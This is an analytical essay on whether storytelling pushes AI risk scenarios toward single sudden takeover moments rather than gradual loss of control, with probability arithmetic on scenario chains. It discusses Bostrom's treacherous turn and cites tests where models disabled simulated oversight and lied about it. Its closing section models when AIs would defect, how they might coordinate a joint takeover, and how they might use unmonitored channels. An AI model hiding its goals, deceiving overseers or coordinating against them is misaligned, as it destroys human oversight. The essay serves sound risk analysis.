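# Narrative bias toward single turning points in AI risk scenarios

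## What counts as a turning point in an AI risk scenario

An AI risk scenario is a step-by-step account of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm. Forecasters, academics and policy institutes write them, and many end with humans losing control of AI systems or of the institutions those systems run. Some scenarios place this loss in a single act that takes hours or days, while gradual scenarios spread it over many small changes, so that nobody could identify the day it happened. The worry about narrative bias is that writers choose between these forms because of how stories work, or because they misjudge probabilities, rather than because the evidence favours one.

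The same events can be described with a single turning point or without one. Suppose that in the 2030s one company's AI systems run a country's electricity grid, its ports and most of its payments. Parliament orders the company to put people back in charge, but the systems do not hand over control.

When the scenario is told as a seizure of power, every administrator's password stops working on a Sunday in March, forty minutes before the order takes effect. Copies of the system lock the staff out of the data centres and take over the switching stations. By Monday morning, no government can turn the copies off.

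A version of the scenario told as a decline takes twelve years. One ministry after another lets AI systems make its decisions because they cost less and make fewer mistakes. The engineers who could run the grid by hand retire. Parliament votes to reverse the policy, but the order has no effect, and people get used to their votes changing very little.

The seizure version leaves out the years when the systems were installed in the switching stations. The decline version covers the Sunday in five words. Someone who read only the seizure version would probably want better security, while someone who read only the decline version would want to keep the engineers on.

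### Who writes scenarios, and for what

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers that use scenarios to explore the future of computing. It describes the main goal of these scenarios as using narratives to map how a technology could develop and how society could adopt it. Because narrative is part of the method, the presence of a plot is little evidence of narrative bias. What counts as a mistake in the plot depends on the scenario's purpose.

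*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presents its story as a forecast and names predictive accuracy as the goal, so it is fair to ask how probable each event in it is. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a warning about humans losing influence bit by bit. Planners use scenarios differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, advises governments to pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding of preparation, just as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on the odds. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) deals with situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Such work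 understandably starts from an event, because an emergency plan has to specify what it responds to. People who design tabletop exercises for training (discussion-based wargames in which participants play governments, companies or AI systems) likewise have to give the players something to decide.

If a sudden takeover had a two per cent chance of happening, it would be reasonable to build an emergency plan around it, but not a forecast. Readers who mistake the plan for a forecast may think a takeover is more likely than it is.

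### Defection and the treacherous turn

A turning point is a short period after which the outcome is very different from what it could have been before. Defection, in this literature, means that an AI system acts against the people it works for, whether or not it cooperated with them first. A decisive defection moment is a turning point in which AI systems defect with enough power to succeed. Defection can also be small and have no irreversible effects. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it.

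The best-known argument for expecting a turning point comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* called it the treacherous turn: an AI cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher presents the argument as a reply to the proposal that developers keep an AI in a closed test environment, try it in many simulated situations, and release it once it has behaved well often enough. Bostrom answers that an AI with unfriendly goals will also behave well in order to be released, if it is clever enough to understand the test. It has no reason to show those goals until humans can no longer stop it. Since a safe system and a patient unsafe one would both behave well, testers could not tell them apart this way.

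Danaher compares Bostrom's argument about AI to sceptical theism in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists hold that humans cannot infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless, since a god might have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly argues that humans cannot infer what an AI is like from how it seems. Danaher is sympathetic to the worry about AI but thinks this reasoning may prove too much, and that it either reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or gives people a further reason to hold it.

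When judging whether the treacherous turn reflects narrative bias, it matters that the idea rests on an argument that a system that plans ahead has an incentive to behave well for a long time and then suddenly turn against people. Betrayal stories have the same plot, and the resemblance may well help the idea spread, but it does not refute the argument. The argument does not always lead to a sudden break. Bostrom also considered a deceptive AI that never attacks and instead accepts being shut down, because it expects the engineers to build a successor with similar goals.

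### Three dates that stories merge

A turning point in an AI risk scenario can be any of three separate events: the AI begins to work against its operators, humans lose the ability to reverse what is happening, or the takeover becomes visible. These events can happen years apart and not always in that order, although a film can show all three in one scene.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the point of no return as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He focuses on this day because someone choosing a career that will take fifteen years to become useful needs to know when it will be too late to help, which may be long before machines rule the world.

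- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make its goals match human intentions), rival developers will soon have their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weak, narrow AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow down.
- Tools for persuasion have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, although AI is not yet capable of much else.

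In the confined AI example, the point of no return comes before the system has done anything. In the other two examples, it can come without any AI having defected. Kokotajlo adds that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this loss may already have begun, so his "day" is a simplification.

In Bostrom's version, the events come in a different order. If concealment counts as working against the operators, the AI defects first, during testing. The point of no return comes when the AI has become strong enough that opposition would fail, and nobody notices it. The strike comes last, so even in the standard sudden scenario, the most dramatic event happens after the outcome is settled.

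In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permission to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. They compare it to a bomb that has its wires and explosive in place and lacks only a spark. The spark may be misalignment, meaning goals that depart from what people intended, but it may also be a malfunction, so a turning point need not be a defection. Until something sets the system off, they call loss of control "suspended", and they expect that people living through such a period might not know whether it is suspended or why. They also think that safeguards could prolong this suspension, so a state of vulnerability is not yet a point of no return.

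The point of no return is the hardest of the three dates to determine, because it depends on who is acting and what means they have. A car rolling towards a cliff reaches the point of no return sooner if its brakes are worn. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control comes in degrees and is relative to a particular person or group and a particular level of goal. The description "irreversible" is therefore incomplete unless the writer adds for whom. In the grid example, parliament may have lost control while the company's technicians, who have keys to the switching stations, have not. A country might lose control of its ports and still be able to feed itself.

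Definitions in policy documents often blur the difference between loss of control that is very hard to reverse and loss of control that is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on scenarios in which regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible", but only "impossible" describes a point of no return. Stix and colleagues distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult but possible to contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent, as with human extinction.

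### The invented and the hidden turning point

Critics suspect scenario writers of two opposite errors. An invented turning point is a sharp moment included for the sake of the story rather than because the argument supports it. A hidden turning point is a decisive step that a gradual scenario depends on but does not describe. The Sunday in March might be an invented turning point, and the sentence "The order comes to nothing" might leave out a decisive step.

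Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, comes close to accusing gradual scenarios of hiding turning points. He argues that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All their feedback loops make matters worse, and one formal model he discusses explicitly assumes that nothing outside it will interfere apart from limits on resources. The scenarios leave out social conflict and organised resistance, and therefore the points at which history might have gone another way. This is a good objection, but it does not quite establish a hidden turning point. Jedlička concludes that the gradual scenarios are less likely to come true as written, since people would push back. His argument implies a hidden turning point only if we also assume that the bad outcome happens anyway. In that case, somebody must have pushed back and lost, and the scenario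 should explain how.

A sharp turning point is not in itself a sign of bias, because slow causes often have sudden effects. Depositors can lose confidence in a bank over months, and the bank still fails in a day. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "decisive" failures of connected AI systems as having both an identifiable trigger and a weakness that built up beforehand. Even in the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "boiling frog" account, one of the main gradual ones, damage accumulates until a triggering event brings irreversible collapse, as Kulveit and colleagues report it. A scenario without a sharp turning point is not necessarily careful either. People can find both kinds of scenario more convincing when they include more detail, even though the detail makes them less probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

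Some of the preference for sharp events may come from habit and method rather than storytelling. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and traces the habit of treating it as a binary threshold to the early safety literature. Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity against persistence, but left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its section on loss of control to "active" cases, in which AI systems undermine oversight. A separate section on human autonomy partly covers scenarios like the "passive" ones, in which people come to rely on AI too much. These decisions are reasonable, but sudden events are easier to grade than gradual changes, so people who rely on such documents will read about more sudden events than the authors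 necessarily expect to happen.

The shape of a scenario determines whether people have a chance to learn from mistakes. If the outcome depends on a single moment, people can't recover from the first serious failure, and safety measures have to work without having been tested against the danger they are meant to prevent. Many small steps leave room for failures that people can survive, study and correct. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili describes loss of control as a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already happening, and the institute proposes to track "warning shots" before the point of no return. This plan makes sense only if warning shots occur, and an AI that follows Bostrom's reasoning would avoid giving any. A slow process doesn't guarantee that people learn from it either. In Kokotajlo's example of the profitable narrow systems,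 many people can see what is going wrong, but they still lose the vote.

### Four questions for reading a scenario

How much a writer has to explain about a sudden break depends on the number of AI actors. A single system with a plan can choose when to act, so the break needs little extra explanation. If there are hundreds of systems from competing firms, the writer has to explain why they all act at once. They might share a design, be able to make agreements with one another, or all be hit by the same shock. If no AI is acting against anyone, the scenario may still have a turning point, but the turning point is not a defection.

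The next question is when reversal becomes impossible, and for whom. Scenarios often give a date only for the visible takeover. In the grid story, reversal probably became impossible in the year the last engineer who could run the grid by hand retired, but the seizure version does not mention that engineer.

A scenario may narrate its decisive step without arguing that it would happen. "Every administrator's password stops working" is narration. To argue for that step, a writer would have to explain how the systems came to control the passwords, why nobody had kept a separate way in, and why the attempt was likely to succeed. The decline version also needs an explanation of why parliament's order fails. The courts might have suspended it, the ministries might have found that they could not carry it out, or the systems might have refused it, and of these three different scenarios only the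 last contains a defection.

The final test is whether the outcome still follows if that step is deleted. Suppose the Sunday night is removed from the grid example. If nobody is left who can run the grid, the country has lost control anyway, and the passwords only added drama. If the engineers are still at their posts, the whole outcome depends on that night, and the writer should argue for it as thoroughly as possible. The test is limited because a takeover might be possible by a dozen routes, and a writer can reasonably pick one as an illustration even though deleting it changes nothing. Presenting that route as the only one is a mistake, because readers will then guard against it and leave the others open.

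## The argument that storytelling shapes the forecast

A writer choosing among several routes to an AI takeover may pick the one that makes the best story. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people would overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar. He called this good-story bias, and suggested believing dramatic hypotheses a little less and boring ones a little more. He did not measure the bias, and he described the research on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous.

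Bostrom illustrated good-story bias with a sudden catastrophe, an example that critics of sharp turning points often overlook. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity dies out suddenly, with no warning and no successor. That may be much more probable than human heroes beating off an army of robots, but few people would pay to watch it. As Bostrom described it, the bias favours a struggle that humans might win, and a takeover that is over in an afternoon makes a dull story because it contains no struggle.

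Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, quoted this example in 2007 and went further in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, arguing that correcting for particular distortions is not enough because stories cannot express probabilities. In his parody, a hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc with 45 per cent. Nobody would read a whole novel like that, so novelists choose one weapon even when an honest forecaster would admit to not knowing. Yudkowsky had already remarked in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) that humanity could die out in many ways, but that a list of alternatives makes an "unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

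Yudkowsky also objected to starting a discussion from a film. Someone who asks "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has already picked one very detailed future from an enormous number. As an illustration, Yudkowsky supposed that singling out that future takes 100 bits of evidence, each of which halves the possibilities still open. He argued that about 98 of those bits are needed to find out whether the scenario deserves attention, and that people who start from the film skip that work and argue about the last two.

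People can treat a film as evidence about the future without believing it. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who had watched the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date the machines attack in the story. Yet when someone proposes building a very intelligent AI, people ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were citing a historical precedent. A scenario writer could borrow a plot in the same way. Governments may do this too. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) described policymakers using fictional scenarios, including science fiction, to predict the effects of AI.

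### What each convention would do to a scenario

Readers would struggle to follow a story with forty AI companies, so writers merge them. *AI 2027 as sci fi*, which reads the forecast as fiction, identifies its only named characters as the United States, China, one leading AI company in each country, and the AIs. A small cast makes a sudden defection easier to write, because a single AI does not have to persuade or outwit other AIs before it acts, and most of the people who might have noticed warning signs are left out of the story.

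Stories usually set a protagonist against an opponent who wants something. There is no such opponent when a country loses control through a software fault or through thousands of sensible purchasing decisions, so a writer who follows the convention will tend to turn the fault into a plot by a hostile machine. The two sides also have to be fairly evenly matched. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* gives the example of the AI in *The Matrix*, which is neither friendly enough to create a utopia nor hostile enough to destroy everyone at once. A forecast that followed this convention would overstate how long humans could resist.

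Because rising tension requires each event to be bigger than the one before, writers cut the failed product, the two quiet years, and the early takeover attempt that engineers catch and fix. They also speed events up. The same essay compares the 2011 film *Contagion* with the pandemic that began in 2019. The film's virus kills at least a quarter of the people it infects, within 48 hours. The real virus usually took at least two weeks to kill, and it took four months to spread far enough to set off lockdowns around the world. This single comparison is weak evidence, since a worse virus is possible, but the film differs from the pandemic in the direction we would expect from this convention.

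A story's climax is the most likely source of an invented turning point, because it puts the AI's defection, the point of no return and the visible takeover into one scene. *AI 2027* has a climax, but its events are more spread out. According to *AI 2027 as sci fi*, the turning point comes when someone leaks the news that an AI called Agent-4 is plotting against its makers. In the darker ending, the climax is a deal between the American and Chinese AIs, which kill the humans only after a period of soaring living standards.

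A story with closure needs an ending that settles everything, such as extinction or utopia, which leaves little room for a terrible decade followed by a partial recovery. Some writers start with the ending. In Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, a columnist who has published a book of hypothetical scenarios describes speculative writing as choosing an apocalypse and working backwards. A writer who works this way leaves out whatever doesn't lead to the apocalypse. This is one writer's view, and forecasters may work differently.

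### Lee and the red-pill moment

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the fullest version of the case in 2024, in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. Lee argues that the scenarios are too simple. He does not object to AI risk sounding like science fiction, since self-driving cars once did too.

Lee begins with *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing and the British effort to break German codes in the Second World War. At the film's climax, Turing realises in a bar that German messages repeat common phrases, and he breaks the code in under three minutes. Lee points out that cryptographers of the time would have known this method well, and that Turing and his colleagues spent months refining their techniques. The film also shows about six people doing the work, whereas thousands worked at the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, and by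 the end of the war hundreds of women were operating dozens of the machines. Lee's other example is the Wright brothers. Their first powered flight in 1903 is famous, but few people know about the years of work before and after it that produced a commercially useful aeroplane.

Lee thinks that AI will have no "red-pill moment", a reference to the pill that changes everything for the hero of *The Matrix*. He means a moment when a system becomes able to improve itself and rapidly turns into a superintelligence. Lee points out that AI was already helping to build AI in 2024. In Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, he counted more than 30 uses of earlier Llama-based models to filter or generate training data. Meanwhile, the number of people credited had risen from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736. He concluded that there would be no clear day on which AI took over the job, and that even if there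 were, productivity need not jump, because AI would already be doing most of the work. Lee expected each generation to make the next a little easier to build, much as before. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

A reader's comment under Lee's essay shows how steady progress could still lead to a jump. The reader argued that self-improvement dominates only once AI has removed the last few human bottlenecks. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can run at most ten times faster than before, however fast the machines are. Once AI takes over that tenth as well, the limit disappears. Whether real AI research has bottlenecks like this is an empirical question that film plots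 can't help answer.

Lee also objects to the idea of a lone superintelligence. A computer will beat a person at chess, but a person with her own chess program has a much fairer fight. People could likewise ask their own AI assistants how to defend themselves against an AI that was trying to take over. Lee expects companies to keep selling access widely because a single copy of a model cannot efficiently use all the world's computing power. This is a good argument against a story with only one AI in it, but it is weaker if the assistants are copies of the same model as the attacker, since they may share its flaws.

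Lee also criticizes gradual scenarios, such as those of Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, in which billions of AI systems slowly become richer and more powerful than people. He suspects that both writers are picturing film characters with greed and ambition. He notes that Waymo's driving software may decide to cross a double yellow line to get round a parked car, but it does not choose customers or set prices. Lee expects people to keep making such strategic decisions. One objection is that humans could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning well enough to overrule it. Lee calls this the film cliché of the misunderstood genius and points out that the real Turing had to explain his machine to his superiors. Others, including the essayist Gwern Branwen, expect competition to push humans out of strategic decisions because waiting for human approval is slow.

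Lee's red-pill argument is about how capable AI becomes, so it doesn't rule out a decisive moment when AI defects. Capability could grow smoothly for ten years, and an AI could still wait until the ninth to turn on people. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told National Geographic that there may never be a moment when machines reach general intelligence, because their abilities develop so unevenly. Someone who agrees with him could still worry about a sudden takeover.

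### Replies to the film comparison

A scenario that resembles a film can still be accurate. The pseudonymous writer skluug argues that people may one day build AI that is more powerful than they are and doesn't share their goals, and that this makes rogue AI both a good plot and a real concern. Even in *The Terminator*, the AI attacks people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them, which is close to the motive researchers discuss. *Many important technologies start out as science fiction before becoming real* offers a weaker defence, because plenty of technologies in science fiction never became real.

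A preference for dramatic stories can skew which scenarios get published without making any particular scenario wrong. Suppose writers had thought of 100 equally well-argued scenarios, 10 with a sudden takeover and 90 without. If they published half of the sudden ones and a tenth of the rest, readers would find five sudden scenarios and nine others. Sudden takeovers would make up 36 per cent of the published scenarios but only 10 per cent of those the writers had thought of. The published proportion would be unreliable, but readers would have no new reason to reject any of the five.

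Short events do sometimes change history. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed $125 billion against less than $5 billion of its own money and lost more than $500 million on a single day in 1998. The danger built up as the fund borrowed, but the losses came quickly. Lee's claim that crucial moments are rare may well be true of wars and inventions but have little bearing on systems that are already fragile.

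Concrete scenarios are also easier to criticise. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, describes drafting a later scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to check compliance, much of which did not exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it. A vague call for cooperation would have hidden this problem. The group admits that a scenario follows only one path, and that writing one can make people more confident while they are still confused about parts of it.

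In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, a 2025 critique, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes advantage of this concreteness by going through the forecast system by system. He argues that it relies on narrative technique where it should be forecasting. When the story reaches Agent-3, for example, it describes a briefing for the President instead of explaining how anybody built the system. Marcus could spot the missing explanation because the forecast gives Agent-3 a name and a date.

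But a sharp turning point can also be hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares for drawing a line between the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after, when safety measures have to work on the first try. It asks why the line should be sharp, since Microsoft, for instance, is hard to shut down yet cannot take over the world. It also objects that their theory makes no testable predictions about AI before the line. Commenters replied that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. If so, both sides would expect no trouble from weaker systems, so its absence cannot settle the dispute.

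### The literary appeal of decline

Slow ruin has its own literary tradition. In many tragedies, the hero's flaw settles the outcome early, and the audience watches it unfold. Historians of fallen empires know the ending, so in their accounts every bad harvest and weak emperor seems to lead to it. These storytelling habits could explain why Jedlička finds so little resistance in gradual scenarios, and they can lead a writer to hide a turning point. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom described an erosion of human values that might take a very long time but that near-term choices could make inevitable. A writer drawn to melancholy stories could easily describe the erosion and leave out those choices.

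The boiling frog also owes its popularity to storytelling. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* points out that frogs jump out of the pot however slowly the water heats up, but people still use the image because it neatly illustrates a failure to notice gradual change. The error about frogs does not refute gradual scenarios, which need evidence about institutions and AI systems.

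Wanting to seem respectable may push writers the same way. skluug suspects that many people who work on AI risk reject the *Terminator* comparison mainly because they do not want to sound crazy. As an example, skluug cites a Vox article that argued an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the film and drew on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the more violent one, AI systems seek influence. The article took this to mean persuading people and left out armies, but Christiano later explained that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. He could not tell whether the misreading led to the "creepier" theme or resulted from it.

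Academic research has probably favored single events over gradual scenarios. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue that researchers on existential risk have concentrated on "one-hit-KO" risks, single events with a direct path to extinction, and have neglected slower and less direct routes. They attribute this to how the field defines its subject and do not mention films. A shortage of gradual scenarios in that literature would therefore not by itself be evidence of good-story bias.

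### How to recognise a story-driven turning point

*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* recommends more scepticism towards a prediction if it would make a successful film, if it would mean living in interesting times, and if it is due within three or four decades. This test is too blunt, because in 2011 it would have cast doubt on a forecast of worldwide lockdowns within ten years.

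Changing a scenario's assumptions can help show whether storytelling shaped its turning point. A turning point based on an argument depends on stated conditions, such as one AI being far ahead of its rivals. Without that condition, the takeover should come later, become less likely or disappear. If it stays exactly where it was, the author probably wanted a climax there. The same check works on a collection of scenarios. If their authors disagree about the number of AI systems and the quality of security but all put the takeover three quarters of the way through the text, storytelling is a likely explanation, although they might also have copied one another.

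Early drafts would help show where a turning point came from. The *AI 2027* team made its predictions before the blogger Scott Alexander helped turn them into a narrative, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). If a turning point was already in those predictions, it cannot have come from the rewriting, though it could have come from novels the forecasters had read.

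*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes another approach, in which one group writes detailed accounts of catastrophes and insurance underwriters independently assign the probabilities. For an AI scenario, one set of assessors could read the full story while another read a plain list of the same conditions and events. If the first set thought the takeover much more likely, the storytelling would have raised their estimate without adding any evidence. This would test the story's effect on readers, as experiments on plot reversals do. Testing an author would require changing the facts and asking for a new draft. The author of the grid story, for instance, could be told that the engineers still have their keys and know how to run the switching stations by hand. If the country still loses control on the same Sunday in March, and the new draft doesn't explain why the keys didn't help, then the storytelling,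 rather than the facts, produced that turning point.

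## What probability theory says about sharp and gradual scenarios

A scenario can be improbable even if each step sounds likely, because all of its steps have to happen. The examples below use round numbers to show the arithmetic, not to estimate the risk from AI.

Suppose a takeover story has ten steps. A company builds a very capable AI, the AI acquires goals that nobody intended, the company's tests fail to reveal them, and so on until humans have lost control. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given that all the earlier ones happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 0.11.

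The writer then adds a date, a company and a method. Suppose a takeover of this kind has one chance in four of happening in 2031, one in two of starting at the company in the story, and one in five of working through the electricity grid. The date lowers the probability from 0.11 to 0.027, the company lowers it to 0.013, and the method lowers it to 0.0027, or about one in 370.

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) warned that details like these can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. He suggested adding up the improbability of each claim in bits, where one chance in two counts as one bit and one chance in four as two. The ten steps add up to 3.2 bits and the three details to 5.3, although the argument for a takeover doesn't depend on the details. A reader who finds the story far-fetched can cross out 2031, the company and the grid, but the ten steps still have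 a probability of 0.11.

Yudkowsky advises taking each detail separately and asking how the author knows it. In one of his examples, a futurist describes a nanotechnological arms race that begins when China refuses to abide by an international agreement. Evidence that such an arms race could happen is not evidence that China would start it.

Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay objected that most scenarios are meant to show that something similar will happen, and that specific examples are easier to understand. Another commenter pointed out that a detail can be informative. A forecaster who had never thought of the grid as a way to take over a country might reasonably think a takeover more likely after reading about it. But the forecaster should also raise the probability of a takeover by any method, which cannot be lower than the probability of a takeover through the grid.

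### Several routes to the same outcome

Suppose there are four other routes to a takeover, each as probable as the ten-step story, and all five are independent. The chance that none of the five happens is (1 − 0.107)^5, or about 0.57, so the chance of at least one is about 0.43. A critic could be right that each story will probably not happen and still be wrong to conclude that a takeover is very unlikely.

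This result depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all five share their first five steps and differ only in the last five, the chance of at least one succeeding drops to 0.28, because a failure in any shared step blocks every route. Published takeover scenarios often share steps, such as a company building a very capable AI with unintended goals. Treating ten scenarios that share steps as ten separate reasons to worry counts the shared assumptions ten times.

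*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 0.05, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.40. A writer who puts each at 0.10 gets 0.65. People rarely do this calculation explicitly, and the essay suggests that they are more likely to call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit.

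### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky warned of the opposite error to the one in his 2007 essay. He argued that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, and called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and so about a 2 per cent chance of winning. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while Trump's chance on prediction markets was 74 per cent.

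According to Yudkowsky, the main mistake is to ignore what success at one stage reveals about the next. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, so the chance of passing the fifth is better than even. Forecasters may also overlook other routes to the same result, and they tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so every extra stage lowers the overall estimate. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later account, allows that a low forecast for Trump might have been reasonable in advance. It criticises the expectation that the last two stages would still be 50% chances in a world where Trump had already passed four.

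The same problem affects the ten-step takeover. An AI that has hidden its goals from testers and copied itself out of a data centre is very capable, so its next step is more likely to succeed. If the right figure for each step is 0.95 instead of 0.8, the scenario's probability rises from 0.11 to 0.60. If it is 0.7, the probability falls to 0.03. Few readers would argue much about whether a single step deserves 0.8 or 0.95, so a small product is weak evidence against a scenario unless whoever calculated it can defend the individual numbers.

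Not everyone accepted that this was a fallacy. The example Yudkowsky considered worst was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because one seemed far more likely than the rest. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said its best forecasters used this approach all the time. Dividing an event into stages is therefore not a mistake in itself. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (Van Gelder, 2016) discusses both Yudkowsky's warning and the more basic error of not multiplying the probabilities in a chain at all. Readers may overestimate the probability of a takeover story they like by forgetting to multiply, or underestimate the probability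 of one they dislike by dividing it into too many stages.

### Small risks that accumulate

Some dangers come back every year instead of depending on a chain of steps. If a disaster has probability p each year, and the years are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.02 and n = 50, that is about 0.64. No year is special, since every year has the same 2 per cent risk. A scenario that sets the first disaster in year 31 adds only a date to this model, and the probability of that date is about 1 per cent.

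The yearly risk can also grow as a system gets weaker. Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, gives the example of banks that gradually hold less cash. The banking system withstands shocks until reserves fall below some critical level. Suppose the yearly risk rises in equal steps from zero to 4 per cent over fifty years. The chance of a disaster over the whole period is still about 0.64, but the chance in the first 25 years is only 0.22, compared with 0.40 when the risk is a constant 2 per cent. People who had lived through those 25 years without a disaster might well conclude that the system was safe.

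Vredenburgh also explains why governments might not stop such a process. The precautionary principle advises against choices that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. One more AI system adds almost no risk, so the principle would allow it, even if it would forbid the whole series of decisions. A gradual scenario of this kind may leave out a decisive step because the process has none.

### How gradual change can produce a sudden defection

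Suppose an AI gains G if it defects successfully, loses L if it tries and fails, and neither gains nor loses by continuing to cooperate. If its chance of success is p, its expected gain from defecting is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L), so the AI cooperates below that threshold and defects above it.

With G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 0.9. If the AI's chance of success rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.95 over 36 months, it defects in month 34. Its operators see almost three years of good behaviour followed by an attack, although neither the AI nor its surroundings changed abruptly. This is a simple version of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that success is a matter of degree, so there may be no point at which an AI becomes able to take over, only a series of AIs each more likely to succeed than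 the last. The threshold model still gives a date for the attempt, because an AI either makes it or doesn't.

A sudden defection in this model need not be decisive. If the AI expects its makers to replace it, it also loses something by cooperating. If that loss is 4 on the same scale, the threshold falls to (9 − 4)/10, or 0.5, and the AI defects in month 18 with an even chance of failing. Without that loss, an AI that overestimates its chances by 0.2 would act in month 26, when the true figure was 0.7. An AI that expects its position to keep improving might wait beyond month 34.

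Now suppose there are five AIs with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, each acting alone. If a failure doesn't affect the other AIs' chances of success, they act in months 10, 18, 22, 26 and 34, and at least one almost certainly succeeds. People would probably improve security after a failed takeover, so the last column of the table assumes that each failure lowers every remaining AI's chance of success by 0.2. It also assumes that the first two attempts fail.

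| Threshold | Month of attempt if failures change nothing | Month of attempt if each failure lowers later chances by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 22 | None by month 36 |
| 0.7 | 26 | None by month 36 |
| 0.9 | 34 | None by month 36 |

With this response, the chance of a successful takeover within 36 months falls from more than 0.99 to 0.65. Most of the remaining danger comes from the first two attempts, since people learn from an attempt only if it fails.

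A first attempt could also make others more likely. Carlsmith suggests that it might throw society into disorder, that other AIs might be worse off if they waited after it was discovered, or that they might join in to share the gains. If the attempt in month 10 raised each AI's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, three of the other four AIs would act immediately.

Coordination would also make the attempts happen at the same time. Suppose the five AIs can plan a joint takeover whose chance of success is 0.3 higher than that of an attempt by one of them. That chance reaches 0.9 in month 22, when even the most cautious AI is willing to take part. The bolder ones have a reason to wait for the others, because 0.9 is much better than the 0.3 or 0.5 at which they would have acted alone. If they wait, humans will see no failed attempts before the joint one. Carlsmith points out that AIs may need ways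 to communicate that humans don't monitor, and thinks that preventing coordination could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman. It is harder to stop copies of the same model from acting together, since they may have the same threshold and reach it at the same time without communicating.

### The first attempt that has to succeed

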